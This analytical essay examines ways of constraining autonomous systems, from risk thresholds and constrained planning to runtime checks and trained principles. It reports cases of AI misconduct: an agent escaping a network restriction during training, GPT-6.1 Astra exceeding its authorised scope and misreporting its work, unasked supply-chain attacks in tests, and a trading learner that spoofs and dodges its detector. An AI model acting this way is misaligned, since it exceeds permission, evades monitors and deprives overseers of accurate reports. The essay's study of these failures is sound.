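A machine seldom knows whether its next act will break a constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the question of how to judge an act that carries a minuscule risk of killing an innocent person, if doing so is always wrong. Forbidding every act with any such risk would rule out surgery and driving, while forbidding only acts that are certain to kill would rule out almost nothing. The natural compromise is to permit an act if its chance of breaking the constraint is below some limit, such as 5%.

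Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for such limits. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. He may be doing it on purpose or he may be innocent. Suppose the chance that he is innocent is 4%. That is under the limit, so shooting is permissible. On another slope, a second skier threatens ten more people, and the chance that he is innocent is also 4%, independently of the first. Shooting him is permissible too. But the chance of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is

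1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784, or 7.84%,

which is over the limit. Each shot is allowed, and the pair is forbidden.

The risk keeps growing with repetition, passing 50% after 17 such acts and reaching about 98% after 100. Autonomous systems repeat the same act far more often than any marksman does. If a hospital wanted at most a 5% chance of any death over 10,000 robotic operations, each operation could carry a risk of only about five in a million.

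One reply is to apply the limit to the whole series of acts. This removes the contradiction, but it makes one person's treatment depend on what happened to others. A surgeon who has already used up 4% would have to turn away the next patient, while a colleague who had not yet operated that day could accept that patient at the same risk. It also leaves open whether the series covers one robot, one hospital or every robot the maker has sold.

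Another reply is to ignore very small chances. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains that absolute moral theories can then give enough guidance in risky situations. But small chances add up. A machine that ignores a one-in-a-million risk a million times has about a 63% chance of causing the harm at least once.

The problem disappears if the machine multiplies each harm by its probability and adds up the results, as in expected-utility theory. Two acts that each carry a 4% risk then count twice as much as one. But the machine is then weighing killing against other considerations again, and Tarsney objects that this loses most of what made constraints distinctive.

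Tarsney tries to show that a limit can follow from the idea of an absolute duty, so that nobody has to pick it. Suppose you have tickets to a big game this afternoon but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. Breaking a promise is worse than any ordinary outcome, and he represents it as −∞. Keeping one is better than any ordinary outcome, so it gets +∞. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Now compare the chance of reaching at least each level of value when the probability of a promise is 0.5:

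| | At least 5 | At least 20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the house | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level, and more likely to reach some levels. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and it makes choosing the game hard to defend. If the probability of a promise drops below 0.5, the game becomes more likely to reach 20 and painting no longer dominates, so the limit in this simple case is 0.5.

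This answers the complaint that any limit would be arbitrary, but the limit it sets is very high. Dominance alone would not rule out an act with a 49% chance of killing an innocent person, and no hospital would run a robot under that limit. Tarsney also replies to the adding-up problem, though he calls his reply "intuitively imperfect". For now, whoever sets a risk limit for a machine has to choose the number and the set of acts it covers. The most sensible set is probably the deployer's total use over a fixed period, because the deployer decides how often the machine acts.

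### Who decides

Someone has to make those choices. Nallur found no consensus on which ethical theory suits which domain. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to the "stakeholders" who must approve a system, including owners, regulators and the people it affects. They expect these stakeholders to disagree. Fisher and colleagues warn that a manufacturer may impose its own culture's morality on customers who live by a different one.

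One way to decide which ethical constraints to use is to ask the public. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues built a website that showed visitors a driverless car about to crash and asked whom it should spare. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences varied in strength by region, and the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

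The survey's authority comes from its number of respondents, but they were volunteers with internet access, not a representative sample. Popularity is also a poor reason to adopt some of the answers, such as respondents' tendency to favour people of higher social status. The survey also doesn't address the most common problem. Respondents knew exactly who would die, whereas a real car mostly distributes small risks through its speed and the room it leaves a cyclist.

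Germany instead relied on an expert commission appointed by the transport ministry, which published twenty rules for automated driving in 2017. Under these rules, human life takes priority over animals and property, and in an unavoidable accident the software may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The ban on distinguishing by age contradicts the Moral Machine's preference for the young. The commission's authority rested on its members' expertise and its government mandate, and the legislature strengthened it in 2021 by writing the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics into road traffic law. The rules are less clear about numbers, since they forbid setting victims off against one another but allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries. The commission also conceded that nobody can standardise the right answer to a genuine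 dilemma, which is close to McDowell's point.

For language-model agents, the most detailed documents come from the developers. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training them. Most of it describes values for the model to apply with judgement, but it also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. These are side constraints in Nozick's sense, because they limit what the model does itself and do not require it to prevent others from doing the same. They apply in flagrant cases, where the model knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing the forbidden thing, and leave less certain cases to judgement. They therefore limit risk without setting a numerical threshold. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on who gave an instruction. The company's own rules come first,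 then those of the business deploying the model, then the user's requests.

These documents have force because the companies control the training. Users who dislike the rules can go elsewhere, but people affected by someone else's agent cannot. A company can also rewrite its document whenever it likes. Both documents leave much to how the model interprets broad words such as "harm".

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. They worry about an agent that is perfectly loyal to its user and has no scruples, which they call an AI henchman. Law has a claim to authority that a company document lacks, because legislatures and courts make it and, in a democracy, the people it binds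 have some say in it.

Following the law still takes judgement. In *LAWS and the Law*, a paper on autonomous weapons, Schieman identifies three difficulties: legal rules differ greatly in kind, their words shift in meaning, and applying them can require an agent to reason across everything it knows. Law also permits much that is cruel or dishonest, varies between countries, and is sometimes unjust. An agent that obeyed every law of a brutal government would help that government do wrong. Even so, law has the best claim to set the outer limits on agents that can harm outsiders, because it is the only one of these sources that outsiders can both influence and enforce. A developer can use its own document to set stricter limits than the law does, but the document is a weak basis for setting looser ones.

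### The case against moral machines

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins think much of this effort is misdirected. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they examine the reasons researchers give for building machines with moral reasoning, such as preventing harm, earning public trust and producing better moral reasoners than humans, and find none of them good enough. Preventing harm, for example, is a reason to build safe machines, and engineers have long made products safer without giving them morals. People can also use a machine in a morally charged place, such as a hospital ward, without delegating moral decisions to it. They put the burden of proof on the builders and want no further development of commercial moral machines until the builders meet it.

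Their case is strong for machines with a narrow job, and some researchers in machine ethics agree with much of it. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, say it is clearly better to build machines that make no moral judgements of their own, because engineers can evaluate the moral choices during construction and give assurances about what the machine will do. They make an exception for settings too complex or unpredictable for designers to settle those choices beforehand, where they see a machine that makes moral judgements as the only design option.

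AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* goes further and argues that a machine cannot be both generally intelligent and good unless it makes moral judgements. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that this is a reason not to deploy such machines. That answer is consistent, but companies already sell general-purpose agents, and an agent that handles someone's correspondence will be asked to deceive or expose other people in ways its designers did not list. Without moral reasoning built in, the agent would still have to decide how to act on those requests, with less in its design to make it act well.

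## Ways of building a constraint into a system

Once people have agreed on a requirement, an engineer has to make the machine meet it. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. Route A follows a crowded pavement and earns 100 points a trip, with a 0.10 chance of hitting somebody. Route B follows back streets and earns 60 points, with a 0.01 chance. The figures are invented, and no city would accept the risk on route A, but they make the methods easy to compare. How many people the robot hits depends on which method its makers use and on a number that one of them has to choose.

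### Removing actions

The simplest method is to delete the forbidden option. If the makers delete route A, the robot takes route B, however many points route A would have scored.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, distinguish limits on actions, on states and on features of the situation. For the robot, these might be bans on reversing, on being on a railway line, and on crossing a road while the light is red. It is easy to ban an action but harder to ban a state, because the robot could end up on a railway line in many ways, including by accident.

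Engineers usually handle this by modelling the problem as a Markov decision process. The model lists the states the system can be in, the actions it can take in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward for getting there. A program can then search the model for every action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state, and delete it. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, write the condition as

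T(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state s and every forbidden state f,

where π(s) is the action that the policy selects in state s, and T is the probability that this action leads to f.

The guarantee is absolute within the model, but it may leave the system with no permitted way to do its task. Both of the robot's routes carry some risk of a collision, so a ban on any such risk rules out both, and the robot never leaves the depot. Glazier and colleagues tested their own method on grids where one action in ten fails and the agent makes a random move instead. On such a grid, an agent next to a forbidden square has no completely safe move, so under a ban on any risk it would have to avoid the adjacent squares too.

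A ban can also fail to prevent what it was meant to prevent. If the crowded pavement and the equally crowded square beside it are listed as separate places in the model, a robot banned from the pavement may cut across the square.

### Subtracting a penalty

The makers can instead leave both routes available and subtract a penalty P for each collision. Route A is then worth 100 − 0.10P on average and route B is worth 60 − 0.01P, so the robot prefers B only if

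60 − 0.01P > 100 − 0.10P, which means P > 444.4.

With any penalty from 0 to 440, the robot takes route A every time and hits about 100 people in 1,000 trips. With a penalty of 450, it takes route B every time and hits about 10. Svegliato and colleagues warn that small changes to an objective can cause large changes in behaviour, and the makers of a system with thousands of states seldom know which small changes will do this.

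A penalty can also stop working when something else changes. If the delivery firm raises the reward for route A from 100 to 150, the penalty has to exceed 1,000. The old setting of 450 now permits 100 collisions per 1,000 trips, although nobody has changed the program's safety code.

A more basic worry is that a reward function converts every good and bad outcome into the same unit, whoever it affects (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023, *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*). Philosophers dispute whether anyone can do this in a principled way, but a designer who uses a penalty has to do it.

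Glazier and colleagues try to learn penalties from demonstrations so that designers don't have to invent the numbers. Their program uses demonstrations by someone who respects the rules, such as a driver who keeps to the speed limit except in an emergency. It compares this behaviour with what would earn the most reward if there were no rules, and estimates which penalties would best explain the difference. They call the results soft constraints, though the results are penalties. The method is useful when a rule is easier to follow than to state. But it copies whatever trade-offs the demonstrators made, including bad ones. Several sets of penalties can also explain the same behaviour, so the program needs a further assumption to choose between them.

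### Limiting expected harm

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm in a separate account. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the system looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[total reward under π], subject to E[total cost under π] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen and d is the allowance. Glazier and colleagues, who take this framework from the mathematician Eitan Altman, note that an allowance of zero gives a hard constraint, one that the system must never break.

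Suppose each collision costs 1 and the robot's allowance is 0.05 per trip. If it takes route A with probability p, then

0.10p + 0.01(1 − p) ≤ 0.05, so p can be at most 4/9, or about 0.44.

The robot earns the most by taking route A on 44% of its trips, chosen at random, which averages about 78 points a trip and uses the whole allowance. The makers may have meant 0.05 as an upper limit that the robot would normally stay well below, but a system that maximises reward will use the whole allowance if it can, because any unused part is lost reward.

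The guarantee covers only the average risk across trips. On nearly half of its trips, the robot exposes people to a risk of 0.10, twice the limit. Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies from their own planning method, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in an ethical decision. Without randomness, the robot must take route B on every trip. A fixed rota of four trips on A and five on B would also meet the limit exactly and earn the extra points, but I doubt that a pedestrian on the crowded pavement would find it any more acceptable than choosing the route at random.

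The limit still implies a trade-off between collisions and reward, even though nobody wrote one down. Raising the allowance by 0.01 earns the robot another 4.44 points a trip, or 444 points per expected collision, which is the penalty at which it was indifferent between the routes. The limit gives the makers a number they can explain to outsiders, since a pedestrian can understand "at most five collisions per hundred trips" but not "a penalty of 450". The limit also still works when the reward for route A rises to 150, the change that made the penalty fail. The robot still takes that route on only 44% of trips.

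### Keeping the task apart from the moral principle

Svegliato and colleagues generalise this idea. A developer first builds a model of the task alone, such as a map with driving times. A separate "ethical context" holds the morally relevant information, such as which roads pass schools. A moral principle ρ then takes any complete policy and classifies it as moral or immoral within that context. The system has to

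maximise V(π), subject to ρ(π),

where V(π) is how well policy π does the task. Someone can replace the principle without touching the map, or the map without touching the principle.

They built simplified versions of three ethical theories. Divine command theory becomes the list of forbidden states described above. In W. D. Ross's theory, prima facie duties can conflict, so a duty can sometimes give way. This becomes a limit on expected harm, with a penalty for each neglected duty and a tolerance for the total. Virtue ethics becomes a rule that the system may do only what a good driver did in the same state.

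The virtue ethics version loses much of the theory by simplifying it. In McDowell's argument, a virtuous person can tell what to do in a new situation, but this rule permits no action in a state that no demonstration covered. Svegliato and colleagues admit that their versions don't capture every nuance of the theories.

They also define a "price of morality", which is the most that following the principle can cost the task, measured against the best policy that ignores it. For the delivery robot, a ban on route A costs 40 points a trip and the 0.05 allowance costs 22. They measured this price for a simulated car that had to make three journeys across a small city as fast as possible:

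| Rule for the car | Added cost across the three journeys |
|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 15–20% |
| Also never drive at the limit among many pedestrians | 21–28% |
| Fulfil duties of smooth and careful driving, tolerance 3 | 16–24% |
| The same duties, tolerance 9 | 7–19% |
| Copy cautious drivers | 21–28% |
| Also copy drivers who avoid highways and busy places | 30–94% |

Such a table helps whoever has to choose a rule, but it gives only the delay each rule causes, and they also need to know what injuries each rule prevents.

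Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to impose the same requirement on a car in two ways. The car could drive too fast for the conditions at most once per journey on average, and never among many pedestrians. When the experts edited the car's reward, most of their policies either broke the rule or drove more slowly than it required. When they set duties and a tolerance instead, every policy met the rule with exactly one violation, and the work took 24 minutes on average instead of 45. The robot example suggests that this is because editing a reward makes behaviour jump from one extreme to another, while an average of one violation often lies between them. The sample was small, though, and the requirement was already in the form that a tolerance expresses directly.

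### Checking each action before it happens

A runtime check inspects the output of a system's policy without changing the policy. Roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed the first practical version, an "ethical governor" that sits between a robot's decision and its motors and blocks unethical actions. Winfield, Michael and colleagues report in *Machine Ethics* that the original proposal was never tried on real robots. Arkin later helped put a governor into a robot that watches a patient talking to a healthcare adviser. The robot senses how loudly the patient speaks, whether the patient stands up to leave, and when the adviser asks the patient to take medicine. It can warn the adviser if the patient's records show an earlier bad reaction to that medicine.

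Alan Winfield's "consequence engine" predicts the outcome of each action a robot could take, much like the software in the robot that he and Vanderelst gave Asimov's laws. It also predicts how people nearby are likely to move, so it can reject actions that would harm them. Winfield and colleagues counted only five laboratory demonstrations of ethical robots of any kind, all with very limited ethics and far from practical use.

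A check that blocks any action with more than a 0.05 chance of harm rules out route A, so the delivery robot takes route B and earns 60 points. This limit uses the same number as the expected-harm limit but applies to each trip separately, so the robot cannot offset a risky trip on the crowded pavement with safer trips on quiet streets.

An advantage of a runtime check is that engineers can add one to a policy they don't understand, such as a neural network's, because the check is a short program that they can test by itself. However, the network must not be able to edit the check, since an agent that can do so may be slowed down by it but isn't really constrained. OpenAI's agents, for example, took control of the service meant to contain them.

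Checks of this kind don't look ahead. Svegliato and colleagues call the ethical governor "myopic" because it considers only the system's immediate reaction at each step. Suppose the robot starts across a long, empty footbridge, and every metre passes the check. Then a school lets out, children run onto the bridge from both ends, and going forward, going back and standing still all carry a risk above 0.05. A planner that considered the whole journey would have avoided the bridge at that hour, but the check detects the problem only when no safe action is left. Checks on single actions also miss harm that comes from a pattern of actions, so catching spoofing takes more than a limit on each order.

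The engineers must also decide what the robot does when the check blocks every proposed action. Stopping is the usual choice, but it suits a surgical instrument at the edge of a no-go zone better than a robot on a crowded bridge.

The check also needs the right facts, because even a perfect rule won't protect a child the camera has missed. Winfield and colleagues stress how hard it is for a machine to recognise that a person is in danger. A frail person is at greater risk than a fit one, and the risk changes again if a nurse is in the room.

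A monitor that raises an alarm after a breach is weaker still, because it doesn't prevent the breach. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September in which an OpenAI agent, training in an environment meant to be offline, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, when the agent had already reached the chatbot, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

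### What the numbers decide

Each setting gives the delivery robot a different record over 1,000 trips:

| Setting | Trips on route A | Points per trip | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 400 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty of 500 | 0% | 60 | 10 |
| Expected-harm limit of 0.05 | 44% | 78 | 50 |
| Expected-harm limit of 0.02 | 11% | 64 | 20 |
| Per-action limit of 0.05 | 0% | 60 | 10 |
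| Per-action limit of 0.10 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

(The points exclude any penalties.)

Choosing among these settings is a moral decision, because it determines how many people the robot may hit and what the firm gets in return. An expected-harm limit of 0.05 gives the firm nearly 18,000 more points than a per-action limit of 0.05, but it also leads to 40 more collisions. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one setting over another. A team that copies 0.05 from an earlier project is also making a moral decision, probably without noticing.

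Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, defend such thresholds against the complaint that they are arbitrary. They reply that engineers often set a threshold by studying how frequently the components fail and making a broader case for what is acceptable in the intended use. That is a fair description of good practice, but failure rates show only what a design can achieve. The people who make the broader case still have to decide how much risk a pedestrian should bear so that someone else can receive a parcel.

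### Proving that a program keeps to its principles

Formal verification aims to cover every situation that a model can represent, while testing covers the situations the testers thought of. In model checking, a common form of formal verification, a program works through all the states the system could reach in the model and checks whether a stated property holds in each. If the property fails in some state, the program can usually show the steps that led there.

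Louise Dennis and colleagues applied model checking to ethical choices in 2016. According to Nallur, their system chooses among plans, each a set of actions that leads towards a goal. The designers write ethical principles as logical formulas and rank them from most to least important. If every available plan violates a principle, the system must choose the least unethical plan. The model checker confirms that the system follows the ranking whenever it selects a plan.

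An uncrewed aircraft with a failing engine might be able to land on a busy road, on a greenhouse, or at an airfield that it may not enter without permission. If its designers rank protecting people above protecting property, and property above the rules of the air, it should choose the airfield. Verification can show that it will do so in every modelled combination of engine trouble, weather and available landing sites. No amount of reward for a quick landing can change the result, because the ranking doesn't trade one principle against another.

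A proof of this kind covers only the program's choice given its beliefs. If the program misidentifies the greenhouse as an empty field, the aircraft can make the wrong choice even though the proof holds. The proof also doesn't show that the ranking is right. A strict ranking would have the aircraft destroy any number of greenhouses to spare one person a bruise, unless someone wrote the principles with finer distinctions.

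Kolker and colleagues object that this approach, like several others that rank principles, assumes that each action has a definite result. But every landing carries some small risk to people on the ground. The designers must decide how large a risk violates the top principle, so they still need the threshold that the ranking seemed to avoid.

Nashed and colleagues argue that in any planning system, a policy can be optimal and satisfy every constraint in the model but not in the real world. They imagine a power company whose software decides when to cut off electricity during a shortage. If the model merges several neighbourhoods into one to save computing time, the system will black out people it did not need to, because it cannot represent a smaller cut. They think such faults rarely show up until the system is running among real people, when finding them is expensive and often unsafe.

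### Norms written in logic

Some requirements are hard to express as a list of bad states or a sum of costs. Makarova and Abbas give the example of a home-care robot that has to remind someone to take their medicine, help them shower and make breakfast. A reward for speed is easy to write, but on most days breakfast should follow the shower, medicine should come after breakfast unless the person is fasting, and the person may linger over coffee. A designer who tried to express all of this as penalties would probably get some of it wrong.

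Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Makarova and Abbas use a probabilistic version, in which a designer can write that the robot ought to ensure at least a 0.85 probability of avoiding every hazard until it reaches its goal. They keep this norm separate from the robot's reward and look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the norm.

Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the norm, chosen without regard to reward. It then takes each state in turn, works out how likely the robot would be to fulfil the norm after each available action, discards the actions whose probability is below the threshold, and switches to the most rewarding of the rest if that is an improvement. It stops after a full round with no changes.

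Makarova and Abbas argue that every policy along the way satisfies the norm, so an engineer could stop the process early and still have a compliant robot. But the algorithm as printed appears to allow a policy that breaks the norm. Suppose the norm demands at least a 0.4 chance of a safe journey. Half of all journeys fail at the outset whatever the robot does, and the other half reach a junction where a slow road is always safe and a fast road is safe half the time. Taking the slow road gives an overall chance of 0.5, which satisfies the norm. At the junction, the fast road's chance of 0.5 also passes the test, but taking it lowers the overall chance to 0.25. Checking the starting state again after every change would prevent this.

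The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best compliant policy, because it stops when no single change helps, even though changing two actions together might. It got stuck like this on a simulated grid with only six positions. Letting it try random changes helped, but with the norm about avoiding hazards it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. In the other runs the robot would still comply but be less useful than it could have been, which is better for a safety method than being useful but non-compliant. The low success rate is still a poor sign for larger problems, since the researchers could identify the best policy here only by trying every possible one.

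Penalties may also be unable to express some norms, whatever numbers the designer chooses. Other researchers have proved that, in a related logic, some requirements cannot be captured by any reward based only on the present step, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same is true of their own logic.

### Principles trained into language models

All of these methods need a list of states and actions, or at least a clear description of the action to check. Nobody can list the states of a conversation or everything that an agent with a web browser might do. This may partly explain why, as late as 2023, Nashed and colleagues knew of no ethical decision-making system of this kind in real use. Written principles came into public use differently, when developers began training language models on them.

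In constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model to produce the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits the principles, and the developer uses these choices as the reward for a round of reinforcement learning. People write the principles, but a model applies them to far more cases than people could review.

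OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which followed in 2024, trains a model to reason about the rules. The model receives a request along with the relevant part of the company's policy, and reasons about how the policy applies before it answers. Another model grades the results. The developer then removes the policy from the best examples and trains the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules without being given them. Finally, the developer trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that has access to the policy.

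Unlike deleting specific actions, these methods cover situations that nobody listed in advance. But the principles act only through a score during training, and the finished model has no component that checks each action against the document and blocks violations. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Training makes forbidden text less probable but normally cannot make its probability zero, so the model only tends to follow the principles. If an agent oversteps in one task out of 10,000, and its users give it a million tasks a day, it will overstep about 100 times a day.

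A model's trained tendency to follow a principle can also weaken in situations unlike those in its training. Other parts of the training can work against it too, because even a principle written as an absolute rule is only one of several influences on the training score. For example, a model may be rewarded for finishing tasks and also trained to stay within the user's instructions. When it can't do both, how often it oversteps depends on how much it learned from each.

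Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether the model would carry out supply-chain attacks unasked during simulated cybersecurity work. In such an attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* (2026), Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested less. In some runs, Astra carried on after being told that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

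The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. So 29.2% is closer to a measure of what training alone achieved, and it is more informative about that than the public version's attack rate, which these tests did not measure.

OpenAI's own documentation is more favorable. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports from it that GPT-6 Astra kept to more safety restrictions overall than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve on average across many kinds of restriction and still get much worse at one of them. Anyone deploying a model therefore needs to know how well it keeps to the particular restriction that matters for their use.

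### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking for instructions. In some tests, it also did not accurately report what it had done. Mint adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when that was unsafe.

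Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the same model showed less "model laziness", meaning that it was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports her view that it remains difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. A missing permission and a broken web page can both keep an agent from finishing a task, so training that makes it more persistent with broken pages can easily make it more persistent with missing permissions, unless the training also teaches it to tell them apart. This explanation is plausible but not established, since OpenAI still plans to investigate what caused the decline.

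The false reports are arguably worse than the overstepping. A user who learns that an agent went too far can undo some of the damage and withdraw the agent's access. If the agent misreports what it did, the user loses that chance, and a developer who relies on the agent's reports can't tell how often it oversteps.

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reports its work. Such a bar is a threshold like the robot's 0.05, and OpenAI both set it and judged whether the model had met it. The bar evidently affected the company's decision, since it held back a product it wanted to sell. But the news reports give neither the failure rate nor the rate OpenAI would have accepted, so outsiders cannot tell how many unauthorised actions the company would accept in exchange for a more persistent agent.

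## Trading algorithms that learn manipulation or use inside information

A trading firm that wants to stop its program from manipulating the market has to define manipulation, which is harder than defining a collision for the delivery robot. Manipulation can't be identified from a single order, because traders place and cancel orders all day for honest reasons. Whether their trading is manipulative depends on the sequence of orders and what they are trying to achieve with it.

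### How spoofing makes money

An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that no one has accepted yet. A limit order names a price and waits in the book, while a market order accepts the best price already there. The best bid is the highest price any buyer is offering, and the best ask is the lowest price any seller is offering. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes how electronic order books process each order the instant it arrives. Orders with better prices go first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest goes first.

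Suppose 500 shares are waiting at a best bid of $100.00 and 500 at a best ask of $100.02. A trader with 100 shares to sell adds them at the ask, then offers to buy 2,000 shares at $100.00 without wanting any of them. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measure the tilt of a book as

(buy volume − sell volume) / (buy volume + sell volume),

counting only the volume at the best bid and the best ask. The false order moves the tilt from −0.09 to 0.61, and they call anything above one third "buy-heavy". Other traders take the tilt as a sign that the price will rise, so they hurry to buy at the ask. The trader's 100 shares sell, and the trader cancels the order for 2,000.

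This works because traders respond to the tilt. On Nasdaq in April 2023, an order to sell Cisco shares at the best ask had a 10.1% chance of trading within five seconds when the book was balanced, 17.7% when it was buy-heavy and 6.7% when it was sell-heavy. For Amazon, the chance rose from 46.5% in a balanced book to 56.7% in a buy-heavy one. But most of these tilts presumably came from honest orders, and false orders may move other traders less.

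Under US law, an offer to buy or sell counts as spoofing if the trader intends to withdraw it before anyone accepts it. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including a record $920 million settlement. Because the definition depends on intent, it is unclear whether it covers a program that learns to spoof on its own.

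### A trader that learned to spoof

Byrd tested whether a program could do that in a simulated stock market. The market had 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and ten fast ones who studied it to predict the next price move.

He first wrote a spoofing program by hand and ran it over 1,160 simulated trading days, sometimes in an honest mode for comparison. He recorded every trader's orders and cancellations, cut the records into sequences of 20 actions, and trained a neural network to pick out the spoofer's. About 85,000 of the 2.6 million sequences were spoofing. The detector gives any sequence a score, Θ, between 0 and 1. In testing, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoofing sequence.

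Byrd then replaced the hand-written spoofer with a program trained by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. The program's reward was its profit or loss whenever it sold its shares, minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange.

One version could only buy at the going price, sell everything or do nothing. It could not spoof because it could not cancel orders. It earned an average of $405 a day, lost money on only 5% of days, and scored almost zero on the detector.

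An unrestricted version could also place a waiting order to buy slightly below the current price, cancel its orders, or cancel and replace them. Each of these actions is innocent by itself, and the reward included no term for spoofing. The program learned to spoof anyway, with an average score of 0.755. Its average daily profit ranged from $23,644 to $120,997, depending on the size of its waiting orders. It occasionally had catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when somebody accepted one of its false orders.

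He tried two corrections. The first reduces the reward for a profitable sale according to the detector's score:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ),

where r is the original reward and r′ is the one the program learns from. A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 counts as only $100. This works like a penalty, because a large enough gain from spoofing can still beat an honest one.

The second correction applies when the program chooses an action. The detector scores the sequence that each possible action would produce, and the program multiplies that action's estimated value by 1 − Θ. Because the program picks actions at random, favoring those with higher values, the correction makes spoofing less likely but doesn't block it as a constraint would.

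| Program | Mean daily profit | Detector score | Mean daily result for each order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, written by hand | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Spoofing, written by hand | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learner that cannot cancel | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
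| Learner with reweighted actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

(The unrestricted learner's profit is for the largest order size, while its score averages all sizes. The last column leaves out the fastest order-book trader, which Byrd lists separately.)

The unrestricted learner's spoofing cost the ten order-book traders a total of about $7 million a day, but the learner kept less than 1% of that, so a firm watching only its own profits would greatly underestimate the losses its program caused. Almost all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the book. Byrd suggests that the order-book traders had previously been exploiting those traders, which might reduce sympathy for the order-book traders' losses.

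### What the corrected programs may still be doing

Byrd concludes that the corrected programs earn high profits without learning to spoof. He defines spoofing here as a high detector score, and acknowledges that the corrections can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises. The corrected programs earned about forty times as much as the honest hand-written one, which raises the question of where the money came from.

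His results suggest, though he does not draw this inference, that some of it still came from misleading other traders. Each order-book trader lost around $85,000 a day under the corrected programs, compared with less than $2,000 under the honest ones. The thousand other traders gained, as they do when someone is spoofing. Every group's result was in the same direction as under the hand-written spoofer, and most were about half the size. The detector score fell much further, to less than a tenth of the hand-written spoofer's.

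The detector was also limited to the type of each action and whether it was a buy or a sell, because adding price and quantity did not improve its accuracy in the simulation. It therefore could not tell an order for ten shares from an order for ten thousand. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) uses both the size of an order and its distance from the best price to detect spoofing in real time on cryptocurrency exchanges.

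Training against a detector also rewards a program for manipulation that the detector misses. In an invented example, plain spoofing earns $60,000 with a detector score of 0.9, a less recognisable form earns $22,000 with a score of 0.05, and honest trading earns $500 with a score of 0. After the correction, these profits count as $6,000, $20,900 and $500, so the program learns the less recognisable form. The penalty for test tampering had the same effect on the coding agent described earlier.

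Honest waiting orders might also account for some of the profit and some of the other traders' losses. The corrected programs could place waiting orders to buy, which neither honest program did. Buying this way is legal and often cheaper, and a large order tilts the order book even when the trader wants it filled.

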